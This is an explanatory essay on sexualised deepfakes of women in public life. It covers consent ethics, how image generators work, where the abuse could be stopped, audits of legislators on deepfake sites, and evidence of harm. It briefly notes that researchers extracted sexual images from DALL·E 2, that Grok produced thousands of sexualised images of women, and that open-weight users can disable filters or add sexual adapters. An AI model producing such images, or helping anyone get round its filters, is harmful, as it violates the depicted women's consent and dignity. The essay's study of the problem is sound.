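# Can safeguards in AI image generators curb sexualised deepfakes of women in public life?

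## What are sexualised deepfakes, and at what points can they be stopped?

A sexualised deepfake is a realistic image or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows an identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without her consent. The word combines "deep learning", the method behind most modern AI, and "fake". It began as the username of a Reddit member who in 2017 posted pornographic videos bearing the faces of famous women. Researchers and lawmakers class sexualised deepfakes as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a wider category that also covers real intimate photographs taken or shared without consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that campaigners object to the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" implies that the woman agreed.

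Making a convincing fake once took skill and time, but now one photograph and a few minutes can be enough. Women in public life are frequent targets, and Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, names politicians, journalists and activists. Websites can delete an image and courts can punish its maker, but only once it exists. The companies that build and run image generators can act sooner, and how much abuse they can prevent depends a good deal on how the generators work and who runs them.

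### Why nobody has to be fooled

Mahr argues that the focus of early debate about deepfakes on deception, such as fake speeches that mislead voters, misses what sexual deepfakes do. In 2018, a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub was circulated in retaliation for her outspoken work. Few people believed it was real, but it still set off a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), an ongoing study, found that women in Bangladesh face blame and social sanction over such images even when people know they are fake. Labelling an image as fake therefore does little for the woman in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that some AI-generated content, such as child sexual abuse material, causes harm even when viewers can clearly tell it is synthetic.

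In those cases the damage came from what other people did after seeing or hearing of the image. Philosophers have also asked whether making the image is itself a wrong to the woman depicted. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) starts from ordinary photography, where consenting to sex does not mean consenting to a hidden camera, so making a sexual image of someone requires separate permission. Benn argues that this permission is needed partly because others can identify the person in the photograph. They can identify her in a deepfake too, so making one without her consent wrongs her, whether or not viewers think it is real. Benn finds privacy a weaker explanation, because a deepfake made from a public portrait reveals nothing private.

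Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a forged cheque. A owes B £50, but before A can pay, B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly £50. The sum is correct, but B has still wronged A by making a decision that was A's to make. On this view, adding a disclaimer to a sexualised deepfake does not make it permissible, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the forgery permissible. Nor is the deepfake permissible because the woman shown put the original photograph online herself, since publishing a picture does not give permission for every use of it.

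Story and Jenkins, whose 2023 paper Kirkpatrick quotes, think it "not obvious" that a person who makes such an image and keeps it strictly private does anything inherently wrong; it may be closer to a fantasy. Kirkpatrick concedes that intuitions cannot settle the question. I don't think the disagreement matters much for the design of safeguards, though, because it concerns an image that can never leave its maker's computer, and no real file is guaranteed to stay there. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) makes a distinction that does matter. Some harms, such as threats against public figures, depend on distribution, but the violation of a woman's sexual privacy happens when the image is made, and deleting the copies cannot undo it.

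### How a generator makes a picture

Many current image generators are diffusion models. The name comes from physics, and Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, explains it with a sugar cube whose molecules spread through a cup of tea. Training begins with a clean picture and adds random noise to it in small steps until only noise is left. If x₀ is the clean picture and ε the noise, the picture at step t is

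xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and has to guess ε. Training adjusts the network's parameters, its "weights", so as to shrink the squared difference between the guess and the true noise. After enough pictures the network can run the process backwards: it starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, takes a little away, and repeats until there is a clear image that no camera ever took.

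Left alone, this produces some plausible picture or other. A written request (a prompt, c) steers it. In a common method the network makes two guesses at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

guess = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c) − w · ε(xₜ, no prompt)

With w at zero, the prompt has its ordinary influence. Raising w makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but beyond some point also makes it less realistic. Other generators are designed differently. OpenAI (2025) describes the image generator in its GPT-4o model as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture as a sequence and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. People can use either kind of generator without knowing which it is.

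Making a sexualised deepfake requires the ability to produce both sexual images and a particular person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) attributes the risk to this combination. The ability to produce sexual images comes mainly from the training pictures. The likeness can come from three places.

A model can also learn a person's likeness from its training pictures, if the person is famous enough to appear in them many times. A user can then produce that likeness by typing the person's name. This works for film stars but probably for very few local politicians.

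The second source is a photograph that the user uploads for editing. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Black Forest Labs that generates a new image from a photograph and a written instruction, or from text alone if there is no photograph. The program converts the photograph into a sequence of small units and attaches them to the units of the new image, so the network can use the details of the face as it generates the new image. In one demonstration, the user starts with a photo of a woman whose face is partly covered by an object, has the object removed, moves her to a street in Freiburg and then makes it snow. She remains recognisably the same woman throughout. Each image takes three to five seconds, and the model needs no training on her.

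The third is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. This takes less computing power with an adapter, usually of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The trainer freezes the original weights, adds small grids of numbers and trains only those. This produces a small add-on file that changes what the base model generates. An adapter made to reproduce one real person's appearance is called a likeness model. Hawkins and colleagues report that as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer can be enough to make one. An adapter can also add the ability to produce sexual images, which makes it harder for developers to keep that ability out of their models.

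### From face-swapping to editing by instruction

The deepfake tools of 2017 put one person's face on another person's body in existing footage. They required technical skill and gave uneven results, but they still spread. According to Ding and colleagues, the Reddit forum where the practice started had more than 90,000 subscribers before Reddit banned it in February 2018. In 2019, an app called DeepNude produced fake nudes from a single photograph. Its developers had trained it only on pictures of women, so it could not produce fake nudes of men.

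The scale of sexualised deepfake abuse changed after two image generators were released in 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares them. In April OpenAI released DALL·E 2, which ran on the company's own servers with checks on prompts and finished images. OpenAI had also filtered sexual content from its training data. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make NCII of particular people. In August Stability AI published Stable Diffusion with weights that anyone could download. Its training data included a substantial amount of sexual material, and its derivatives became the main tools for this abuse. The first victims were largely celebrities. In September a technique called DreamBooth let users teach a diffusion model one person's appearance from three to five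 pictures, so ordinary social media photographs became enough to target someone.

The two products differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from the open weights and how much from the training data or the filters. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the gap to the combination. They also note that people used a later version of Stable Diffusion, trained on filtered data, far less for sexual images.

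Editing photographs became more convenient in 2025, as new models let users describe the change they wanted in a sentence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), from March, describes a model that takes images as inputs and transforms them, and FLUX.1 Kontext came out in June. By the turn of the year, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were producing thousands of sexualised images of women. Image editing in general keeps improving. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports that edits retain more of the original picture's details.

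### One portrait, six links

In a hypothetical case, a man dislikes a local councillor's vote on a housing scheme. He saves her official portrait, a sharp, well-lit picture of her face, from the council's website, uses an app to turn it into a fake nude, and posts the result. A neighbour then finds the fake by searching her name. Several parties are involved between the publication of the portrait and the neighbour's search, and nearly all of them could have intervened.

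| Link | Its part in the abuse | What could happen there | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the generator | Leave sexual pictures out of training; train the model not to produce such images; keep the weights private | Built-in safeguard, or a decision about release |
| Model-hosting site | Offers weights and adapters for download | Refuse or delete likeness models and sexual adapters | Moderation of models |
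| App or chatbot | Takes the portrait and returns the fake | Check the request, the portrait and the result, and block | Filter |
| User | Asks for the fake and posts it | Prosecution, or a lawsuit by the councillor | Legal penalty |
| Sharing platform | Shows the fake to others | Delete it and stop re-uploads | Takedown |
| Search engine | Connects her name to the fake | Drop the result | Delisting |

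Ding and colleagues give a longer list of eleven kinds of technology, which also includes app stores, advertising platforms, payment firms and the companies that keep websites running. Some of these companies have power over deepfake sites. In May 2025 the best-known site for sexualised deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users, closed after an unnamed service provider cut it off.

Model-level safeguards are measures in the generator itself, either a filter around the model or a safeguard built into its weights. They act before an image exists, but each covers only one generator, so a user who is refused can try another. Takedown applies whichever tool was used, but it starts late, usually after someone (often the woman depicted) has found and reported the image, and it doesn't remove copies people have already saved. US federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) applies only at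 this later stage, when images are distributed.

How much a developer can do depends above all on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, so every request passes through the operator's systems, and the operator can improve a failing filter within days. One company may also control several stages between generating an image and publishing it. Grok posted its images directly in replies on X, Musk's social network, so the company behind the generator also had control over where they were published. Such a company has the most power to prevent the abuse, and it can't blame a company earlier in the chain when it fails to do so.

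The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and alter it. Many artists and programmers adapt such models to their own work and run them on their own machines. However, the developer no longer sees users' requests, and Kamachee and colleagues consider usage terms effectively unenforceable once the weights are released. People who run a model themselves can also switch off any separate filter that came with it, which leaves only the safeguards built into the weights. Batifol and colleagues report training FLUX.1 Kontext to prevent NCII, but experiments are needed to show whether that protection survives fine-tuning.

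Open weights also make it harder to establish who is responsible. Ding and colleagues found that nudifier apps, which make clothed people appear naked, do not name the model they run on. If the councillor's abuser used one of these apps, she will probably never learn which model it ran on. Kamachee and colleagues think the best chance to intervene is with developers and model-hosting sites, since there are few of them compared with apps and users.

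### What is different about public life

Ding and colleagues mention schools in Australia and South Korea that now let pupils take their photographs out of the yearbook. That is a sad remedy, and a female councillor doesn't have even that option. Voters are entitled to know who represents them, so her portrait is published online, along with press pictures and recordings of meetings. A journalist who appears on screen is in much the same position. Advising these women to limit their photographs amounts to advising them to leave public life, so protection has to come from something other than restricting the supply of pictures.

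People must also remain free to mock women in public life. A generator that refused every picture of a politician would prevent some abuse, but it would also block satire and ordinary illustration. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 blocked the names of celebrities, but the company has since changed its approach. According to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Introducing 4o image generation*, OpenAI chose not to block adult public figures in its 2025 model and to apply the safeguards it uses for edits of realistic photographs of people.

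Free speech aside, a filter that refuses to sexualise any real person in a photograph looks like a better rule for the councillor than a list of blocked names. The list might cover a prime minister but would probably leave out a member of a housing committee, and users can upload her photo without giving her name. The filter doesn't need to identify her, and it leaves nearly all political comment alone. Kirkpatrick's distinction between depicting someone and simulating her also supports this rule in borderline cases, since a cartoonist who draws a minister without clothes interprets her, while a generator uses her actual features to fabricate a scene. Realistic images meant as satire are the hard cases, because the right to ridicule the powerful conflicts with a woman's authority over the likeness of her own body.

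## How many women in public life are targeted?

Nobody knows the full number. The best evidence comes from researchers who searched websites known for sexualised deepfakes for the names of legislators. They found matches for about one in six women in the US Congress, one in fourteen in the national parliaments of the European Union (EU) and one in six in the European Parliament, and for very few men. A match doesn't necessarily mean that the site hosted a fake image, and only about one woman in fifty in the national parliaments had a fake online at the time of the search.

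### Congress, 2024

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington think tank that studies disinformation, published the first search of this kind in December 2024. According to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024), the group built a custom search engine and looked up members of Congress by name and nickname on eleven well-known deepfake sites. It found 25 women and one man. Party and home state made no difference, but younger members were more likely to appear.

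The American Sunlight Project's announcement, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, reports 35,239 "mentions" of 26 members, an average of about 1,350 each. The number of different images is probably much smaller, because one video can appear on several pages and one page can repeat a name. The count of members is more reliable than the count of mentions.

Most of the material disappeared soon after the group warned the members' offices, and the researchers could not explain why. According to a news report reprinted in the AI Incident Database, content about 14 of the lawmakers came down. The same search a few weeks later would probably have produced a different number, and any count of this kind has the same weakness.

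### Two European audits

Shultz (2026) ran a much larger search in July 2026 for *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, which the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation published that September. Shultz searched 160 sites for 5,872 sitting members of the EU's 27 national parliaments. Some of these sites host sexualised deepfakes, while others deal in "celebrity leaks" or covert photographs of women in public life. Shultz used eight custom Google search engines, each limited to a share of the sites, collected the results automatically over five days and downloaded none of the images. The search found matches on 36 sites, for nine men and for 138 women from 22 countries.

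In late September, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, did the same for the 720 members of the European Parliament, this time with 200 sites. They found 46 women and four men, from parties across the political spectrum.

Benjamin Shultz is also lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project. Because the three counts share a researcher and much of their method, they confirm one another less than counts by three unconnected teams would.

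### What counts as an exposure

The European audits measure "exposure", meaning any search result that ties a member's name to one of these sites, whether or not an image is live. For the European Parliament, Shultz and colleagues sorted the results like this:

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image of the member, live on a site | 8 |
| A "gateway" page: the member's biography or portrait beside a link to a nudifier app | 22 |
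| Another current result for the name, such as a forum request for a fake | 11 |
| A record in Google's index whose content nobody can find any more | 37 |
| A record in Google's index from a site that authorities have shut down | 26 |

The list has 50 people, but the rows add up to 104 because one member can fall into several rows. The brief reports that 46 of the 50 had at least one leftover record (an entry in either of the last two rows). The first three rows describe things that were still online. Together they cover between 22 members (if everyone in the other two also had a gateway page) and 41 (if nobody appears twice). So between nine and 28 of the 50 were on the list only because of leftover records.

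It is unclear how much a leftover record proves. It may be the trace of a deepfake that someone deleted, but Shultz and colleagues allow that the content may never have existed, since a site can use a politician's name just to attract searches. A gateway page is more serious because it puts a woman's photograph a click or two away from an app that can digitally undress her. According to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026), several of these pages also rated the women's bodies and linked to their social media accounts. Still, a gateway page doesn't show that anyone used the app to make a fake.

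The audit of the national parliaments used six categories because it separated gateway pages that supplied photographs from those that didn't. News reports left out some of the detail in its results. The headline of Saliou (2026), *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, describes all 138 women as victims of pornographic deepfakes. Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, reports that the researchers directly found fake images or videos in 38 cases. Tech Times UK gives the same figure but places all the remaining women on gateway pages, whereas Shultz found many women in every category, including leftover records.

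### How wide is the gap between women and men?

Shultz reports that the odds of being exposed were 33 times as high for women in the national parliaments as for men. A group's odds are the number of people exposed divided by the number not exposed.

The raw version is easy to rebuild. Shultz gives the women's rate as one in fourteen, and Saliou gives the finer figure of 7.3%. If 138 women are 7.3% of the total, there were about 1,890 women, which leaves about 3,980 men. Then

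women's odds = 138 / 1,752 ≈ 0.0788

men's odds = 9 / 3,971 ≈ 0.00227

odds ratio ≈ 0.0788 / 0.00227 ≈ 35

The rounded figure of "one in fourteen" gives an odds ratio of 34. Because exposure is rare in both groups, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, about 32, so "33 times likelier" is a fair paraphrase.

The published figure of 33 comes from a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each factor is associated with the odds of exposure while holding the others fixed. Besides gender, Shultz included age, seniority, political leaning, whether the member's name suggested a migration background, and whether the country had a law on deepfakes. Ordinary logistic regression can give greatly inflated estimates when very few people in a group have the outcome, so Shultz used Firth's correction, which pulls such estimates towards moderate values.

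The adjustment lowered the ratio only from 35 to 33, so the differences between women and men in parliament that the model includes, such as age and post, explain little of the gap.

The size of the ratio is much less certain than its direction. A standard 95% confidence interval around the raw figure runs from about 18 to about 68, and it is that wide almost entirely because there were only nine men to compare with. The ratio for Congress is even less certain. The American Sunlight Project says women were 70 times more likely to be targeted, with nearly 16% of the women affected and one of the 386 men. Those rates give an odds ratio of about 73 and a plain ratio of about 62, but a second affected man would have roughly halved either figure. For the European Parliament, where the reported one in six women implies a total of about 276 women, the raw odds ratio is 22, with an interval from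 about 8 to 62. These figures are too uncertain to show that Congress is three times as unequal as the European Parliament.

The tools probably explain part of the gap. DeepNude could not produce fake nudes of men, and Shultz's earlier *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a blog post for the European Digital Media Observatory, notes that many nudifier apps still can't. A gateway page for a male politician would therefore have little to offer visitors.

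### How much is left when only live images count?

The 38 live cases in the national parliaments include at most one man, because eight of the nine men appeared only in leftover search records. That leaves 37 or 38 women out of about 1,890, or 2.0%.

| | National parliaments | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Women searched (approximate) | 1,890 | 276 |
| Women with any exposure | 138 (one in 14) | 46 (one in 6) |
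| Women with a live image | 37 or 38 (one in 50) | 8 (one in 35) |
| Men searched (approximate) | 3,980 | 444 |
| Men with any exposure | 9 | 4 |
| Men with a live image | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Not all the live cases are AI fakes. One is a downloadable model of a member's likeness on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. Shultz notes that fewer than ten of the depictions may have been made with ordinary photo-editing software, but kept them in because the women had not consented to those either. If nine of the women appeared only in photographs edited this way, the rate for AI fakes would fall to about 1.5%, or one woman in 65.

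The two European audits also differ less when only live images are counted. Women in the European Parliament were more than twice as likely as women in national parliaments to have some exposure, but their rate of live images was 2.9%, compared with 2.0%. With only eight cases in the European Parliament, that difference could be due to chance. Most of the gap in overall exposure comes from gateway pages and leftover records.

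The gender gap, however, does not shrink. With 37 women and one man, the odds ratio would be about 80, and with 38 women and no men, it would not be finite. Neither result is worth quoting as a measurement, but both show that the broad definition of exposure did not create the gap.

The right rate to use depends on the question. The live rate measures how many women had a fake that a stranger could find that week. It understates how many have ever had one, because images come and go, as they did with Congress. The broad rate measures how many women have come to the attention of these sites, perhaps including some of whom no fake exists.

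### Could the matches be mistakes?

A search for a name can find the wrong person. To test for this, Shultz ran 100 names from a name generator through the same search. Seven belonged to real adult performers, and the other 93 returned nothing. Shultz takes this as confirmation that the sites target particular people.

The test rules out the possibility that the sites produce a page for any name, but it can't rule out a low rate of spurious pages. When an event doesn't occur in n trials, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n. Here that is 3/93, or roughly 3%, which is well below the 7.3% of women with some exposure.

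The seven performers are more of a problem, because 7% is almost the same as the exposure rate for women. If a member of parliament shares her name with a performer, a search can return results unrelated to her. Shultz says that only valid matches were counted, and a gateway page with a member's portrait and biography leaves no doubt about who is meant. A leftover record with no remaining content is much harder to check. This is another reason to trust the live images and gateway pages more than the total.

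### Are senior women more exposed?

Among women in the national parliaments, current and former cabinet ministers and party leaders were much more likely to be targeted than more junior members. If seniority made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 tries (the p-value rounds to 0.000). Shultz concludes that success in politics has a downside that falls on women in particular.

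The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, since people look for fakes of women they have heard of. The comparison with men is weak because only nine men were exposed, eight of them through leftover records alone. Such data could hardly have shown an effect of seniority among men even if there were one.

The finding about women also needs to be replicated. Shultz's blog post describes a preliminary study of about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, which searched about two dozen sites. Gender was again by far the strongest predictor, but seniority and age predicted little. The two studies also differ on whether national laws are associated with lower exposure. In Congress, younger members were more likely to be targeted. Gender is the only predictor that has held up in all of these studies.

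### What a search for names misses

The audits can find a fake only if someone posted it on one of the chosen sites, with the woman's name attached, on a page Google can index. A great deal of abuse doesn't meet all three conditions.

Searches of deepfake sites miss images sent in private messages. *Who Is the Next Target?*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that someone emailed South Korean local councillors fake pictures that put their faces on naked men lying beside women, then demanded about $50,000 in cryptocurrency to delete them. It adds that there may be more victims than are known. These victims were men, which suggests that men are nearly absent from the audits partly because of where the researchers looked. Extortionists may choose their targets differently from people who post on pornographic sites.

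Images that people make and keep on their own devices are even harder for audits to find. Someone who follows the link on a gateway page, makes a fake and shows it to friends on a phone creates no web page for an audit to count. The audits count gateway pages, so they can't measure how often people use those pages to make fakes.

The lists of names have gaps as well. The national audit covered only lower houses and single-chamber parliaments, so it left out senators. It also left out independents, members without a party group and non-binary members, because Shultz judged these groups too small for the statistics. The 5,872 names are 94.4% of about 6,218 seats. The list also excluded much bigger groups, including mayors, local councillors, candidates and former members, so a woman who gives up her seat because of a fake drops out of the next audit.

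### Counts from other places

Some counts include people the parliamentary audits leave out, but they use quite different methods. During Brazil's 2024 municipal elections, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, looked for political deepfakes of every kind. Its *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) reports 78 confirmed or alleged cases between May and October. Five were pornographic, all targeting women running for office.

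That is 6% of the cases. Shultz's blog post repeats a widely cited estimate that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, but the two figures measure different things. DFRLab monitored news sites, social media and 290 public WhatsApp groups for the Portuguese words for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence". It therefore found cases that people were publicly discussing as deepfakes, and would have missed a fake on a pornographic site that nobody mentioned. DFRLab also notes that people who make such material to cause harm don't label it as fake.

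The Brazilian counts also depend on how DFRLab defined its categories. It defined its pornographic category as deepfakes "targeting female candidates", and it filed a faked video of alleged sexual misconduct by a male mayor under false accusations. One of the five women was shown in a swimsuit in one picture and in bunny ears in another. Those pictures are demeaning but would not meet a definition that requires nudity or a sexual act.

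In 2024 Channel 4 found more than 30 British women politicians on a single deepfake site, among them Angela Rayner, who later became deputy prime minister. The site appeared to have used AI to "nudify" photographs of about a dozen of them, according to The Star's *‘Form of violence’: Deepfake porn is being used to target women politicians*, a report from the news agency AFP. This resembles the pattern in the European audits, where many women were named but fewer appeared in AI nudes. A single site can't give a rate for British politics, because the women on it may also appear elsewhere and other women may appear only elsewhere.

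For most other countries the evidence consists of individual cases. *Fact check* (Wesolowski and Ali, 2026) names Claudia Sheinbaum, the president of Mexico, and Azma Bukhari, a provincial minister in Pakistan, among the women affected. Such cases show how far the abuse has spread but not how common it is. They also show that what counts as compromising depends on local norms. AFP's fact-checkers debunked a video in which a Pakistani lawmaker appeared to hug an unrelated male minister. Many Pakistanis would consider that immoral, but deepfake pornography sites would not carry the video, so audits of those sites would miss it. None of the three parliamentary audits covers a country in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

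Journalists are even harder to count because there is no official list of them. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* counts 58 incidents in Europe between 2022 and 2026 in which someone used AI to obstruct or intimidate a journalist. In 17 of them, scammers used the journalist's reputation to sell something. The cases come from a database of incidents that journalists report themselves, so a woman who doesn't want to draw attention to a sexual deepfake of herself is likely to be missing from it.

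### Is the abuse growing?

Wesolowski and Ali write that female politicians are "increasingly" being targeted. That may well be true, but the counts of politicians can't show it because they aren't comparable. The proportion of women targeted was one in six in Congress (2024), one in fourteen in national parliaments (July 2026) and one in six in the European Parliament (September 2026). The number of sites rose from eleven to 160 to 200, the first count did not use the European categories, and each count covered a different set of politicians.

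Site closures also affect the counts. A leading deepfake site closed in 2025, and authorities seized another in June 2026. Shortly before the national audit came out, New York prosecutors seized eight more sites it covered, which by Shultz's account ended the exposure of 19 members. The October audit still counts a leftover record from a seized site as exposure, so the same seizure can lower one count while its leftover records add to the next. Shultz also thinks the closures have pushed deepfake production out of public view. If so, the number of matches could fall while the abuse grew.

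The supply of sexualised deepfakes and the demand for them both appear to be growing. Open Measures research cited in Shultz's brief found that daily activity on a 4chan board for requesting deepfakes nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, before the board closed in May. The blog post says that links advertising nudifier apps on mainstream social platforms rose by more than 2,400% in two years. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were women in public life, or whether the number of victims rose as fast as the activity.

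To establish a trend, researchers would have to search for the same names on the same sites, using the same categories, at two or more dates. They would also have to treat closed sites separately, so that a seizure was not mistaken for a change in behaviour. Even then, they would find only what search engines index. Shultz, who has run more of these searches than most, writes in the blog post that nobody can reasonably estimate the scale of the problem until platforms and web hosts cooperate.

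## What does the abuse do to the women and to politics?

Sexualised deepfakes humiliate and frighten at least some of the women they depict, and an experiment has shown that they can lower a politician's standing with voters. The evidence that they drive women out of public life is weaker. The two surveys discussed most fully below asked about online abuse in general, including insults and threats as well as deepfakes. Studies of politicians' actual behaviour have had mixed results.

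### Harm to the women themselves

In an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Penny Mordaunt, a former British cabinet minister, calls the abuse "deliberately humiliating and violent" and says the people behind it "don't realise the consequences in the real world". Wesolowski and Ali report that the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, went public in early May 2026 after a sexualised fake of her went viral. A local councillor usually can't answer a fake in front of the whole country as a prime minister can, and her neighbours may see the picture without ever hearing her reply.

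A woman's own account is good evidence that she was harmed, because she knows best whether she feels humiliated or afraid. But individual accounts can't show how often such harm occurs or how long it lasts, because women who shrugged off a fake have little reason to speak publicly, and women who can't bear to discuss it won't.

Surveys reach more women, but their questions are broader. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, analyses answers from 641 women in 119 countries, collected between August and November 2025. About 24% reported being diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression in connection with online violence, and 13% reported the same for post-traumatic stress disorder. The rates were highest among writers and other public communicators, at 39% and 22%.

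These figures cover online violence of every kind, from hate speech to surveillance. Only 6% of the women, about 38 people, reported deepfakes or other manipulated images of themselves, and these weren't necessarily sexual. Even if all 38 had anxiety or depression, they would make up only a quarter of the women who did. The respondents also judged for themselves what had caused their illness. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how sexualised deepfakes affect mental health.

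One question in a 2024 German survey came closer to the subject. The Technical University of Munich ran the survey with HateAid, a non-profit that counsels victims of online hate, and HateAid's *Angegriffen & alleingelassen* (2025) ("Attacked and left alone") gives the results. Among women who had experienced digital violence, 25% (about 90 women) feared that someone might publish fake nudes or intimate recordings of them, compared with 13% of men. The fear seems much more common than the abuse itself, since the July 2026 audit found live images of only about one woman in fifty in the EU's national parliaments, though the two groups differ too much for an exact comparison. A woman may well change what she does because of a fake that nobody has made yet, and counting images doesn't measure that kind of harm.

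### Speaking less and thinking about leaving

Withdrawal can mean anything from avoiding a topic to resigning. In the UN Women survey, 41% of the women said that online violence had led them to censor themselves on social media, and 19% said it had led them to do so in their work. This question too was about online violence in general. Only about 38 women reported a deepfake or manipulated image, so at least 220 of the roughly 260 who censored themselves on social media had reported no such image.

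The way Posetti and colleagues recruited people also limits what the percentages mean. They sought out people who fit the subject (purposive sampling) and had contacts pass the questionnaire on (snowballing). UN Women, UNESCO (the UN's education and culture agency) and the International Center for Journalists distributed it through networks they trusted. This helps to keep out fake responses but favours women who already have ties to organisations concerned with online abuse. Posetti and colleagues say the results are not generalisable. Their sample consisted of journalists, activists, writers and other communicators, with no separate category for politicians.

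Posetti and colleagues also report that the share of women journalists who said they censored themselves on social media rose from 30% in 2020 to 45% in 2025. They found the difference statistically significant, but their test assumes random samples, which neither survey had. The 2025 survey also invited people from the 2020 survey who had agreed to take part in further research. The rise may be real, but it could also reflect a change in who answered.

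Some of the pressure to withdraw comes from the authorities. A quarter of the women in the UN Women survey had reported online violence to the police. Of those, 24% said they were made to feel responsible for protecting themselves, for instance by leaving social media or moving to a less visible role at work.

The German survey had 1,114 participants, 571 of them women. Two thirds were politicians, most of them local, and the others included activists, academics, journalists and influencers. The table shows how the 362 women and 287 men who had experienced digital violence responded to it.

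| Response to digital violence | Affected women | Affected men |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted their use of social media | 66% | 53% |
| At least sometimes considered turning down posts that attract such abuse | 49% | 30% |
| Considered giving up their current political work | 22% | 10% |
| Changed nothing, or saw no effect on their political work | 37% | 58% |

The 22% who had thought of leaving are a share of politically active women who had experienced some form of digital violence. HateAid counts insults, threats, defamation and stalking in that term as well as sexualised deepfakes, so the figure doesn't measure how many women thought of leaving because of a deepfake. Including other groups with the politicians made little difference to the overall rate, since 17% of affected politicians and 16% of the others had considered quitting. In interviews, one state politician said she had dropped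 her candidacy for deputy leader of her state party, and a federal politician said she was going to resign.

### Do self-selected surveys overstate withdrawal?

HateAid describes its survey results as unrepresentative. They probably overstate the share of women who have thought about quitting because of abuse, since those women have more reason than most to answer a questionnaire about it.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If women who had considered leaving were k times as likely to respond as other affected women, then

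observed odds = k × true odds

The observed share of 22% corresponds to odds of about 0.28. If bias doubled those odds, the true share would be about 12%, and if it tripled them, about 9%. The gap between women and men is harder to explain by bias. Women's odds of having considered leaving were about 2.5 times men's, so bias would have to inflate women's odds 2.5 times as much as men's to produce the whole gap.

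Surveys of people in politics can also understate the effect of abuse, because they miss women who decided never to stand and most people who have already left. Only 6% of the politicians in the German survey were former office-holders. If abuse had driven out the women least able to tolerate it, those who remained would look resilient.

A more serious weakness is that women who think about leaving may not leave. In *Toll of Trolls*, Jarman followed the careers of 1,247 American state legislators over four election cycles, from 2015 to 2023. She used language models to label more than three million tweets that mentioned legislators, then measured the hostility each legislator received in the six months before the deadline for declaring a candidacy. Men and women received similar amounts of general hostility, but women received nearly twice as much hostility about their gender. Even so, women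 were less likely than men to leave office when they faced hostility, and more likely to run for a different office.

Jarman suggests that women who expect abuse and can't tolerate it never run for office. The tweets in her study date from 2015 to 2018, before sexualised deepfakes were widespread, and a fake nude may affect a woman differently from an insult. The paper also describes its sample as 370 women and 913 men, which adds up to 1,283 instead of the stated 1,247. The error doesn't overturn the result, but the counts need correcting before anyone relies on the result's exact size.

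*Power has a higher price for women* (2022), a brief from the Swedish research institute SNS, reports that among Swedish members of parliament, men who had experienced more online abuse were more likely to consider leaving politics. There was no such correlation among women. Women did limit their social media use more than men did, and they were more likely to avoid certain subjects, such as migration and gender equality.

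There is stronger evidence that abuse makes women in politics fall silent than that it makes them leave. Janina Steinert and Juergen Pfeffer of TUM describe a survey of the European Parliament in which 17% of the women who had received threats cut back their social media posts, compared with 6% of the men, and 14% of the women reduced their public events. In a study of Brazil's 2022 elections, Luise Koch, Raji Ghawi and colleagues compared the abuse women candidates received each week with the candidates' own activity over eleven months. The candidates tweeted less after weeks with more misogynistic attacks.

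The Brazilian study compares each candidate with herself, so lasting differences between candidates, such as fame or temperament, can't explain its result. Some things that change from week to week still could. A television debate, for example, might prompt a burst of both tweets and abuse, after which the candidate would tweet less anyway. The study also measured misogynistic attacks in general, not sexualised deepfakes specifically.

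Some women have left political roles after abuse. The German broadcaster DW names Yvonne Magwas, a vice president of the German parliament, who stepped down after a campaign of hostility, and Sigrid Kaag, a former deputy prime minister of the Netherlands, who left national politics after repeated threats of violence against her and her family. As DW describes them, neither case involved deepfakes. The cases show that abuse can end a career, but not that a fake image would do so.

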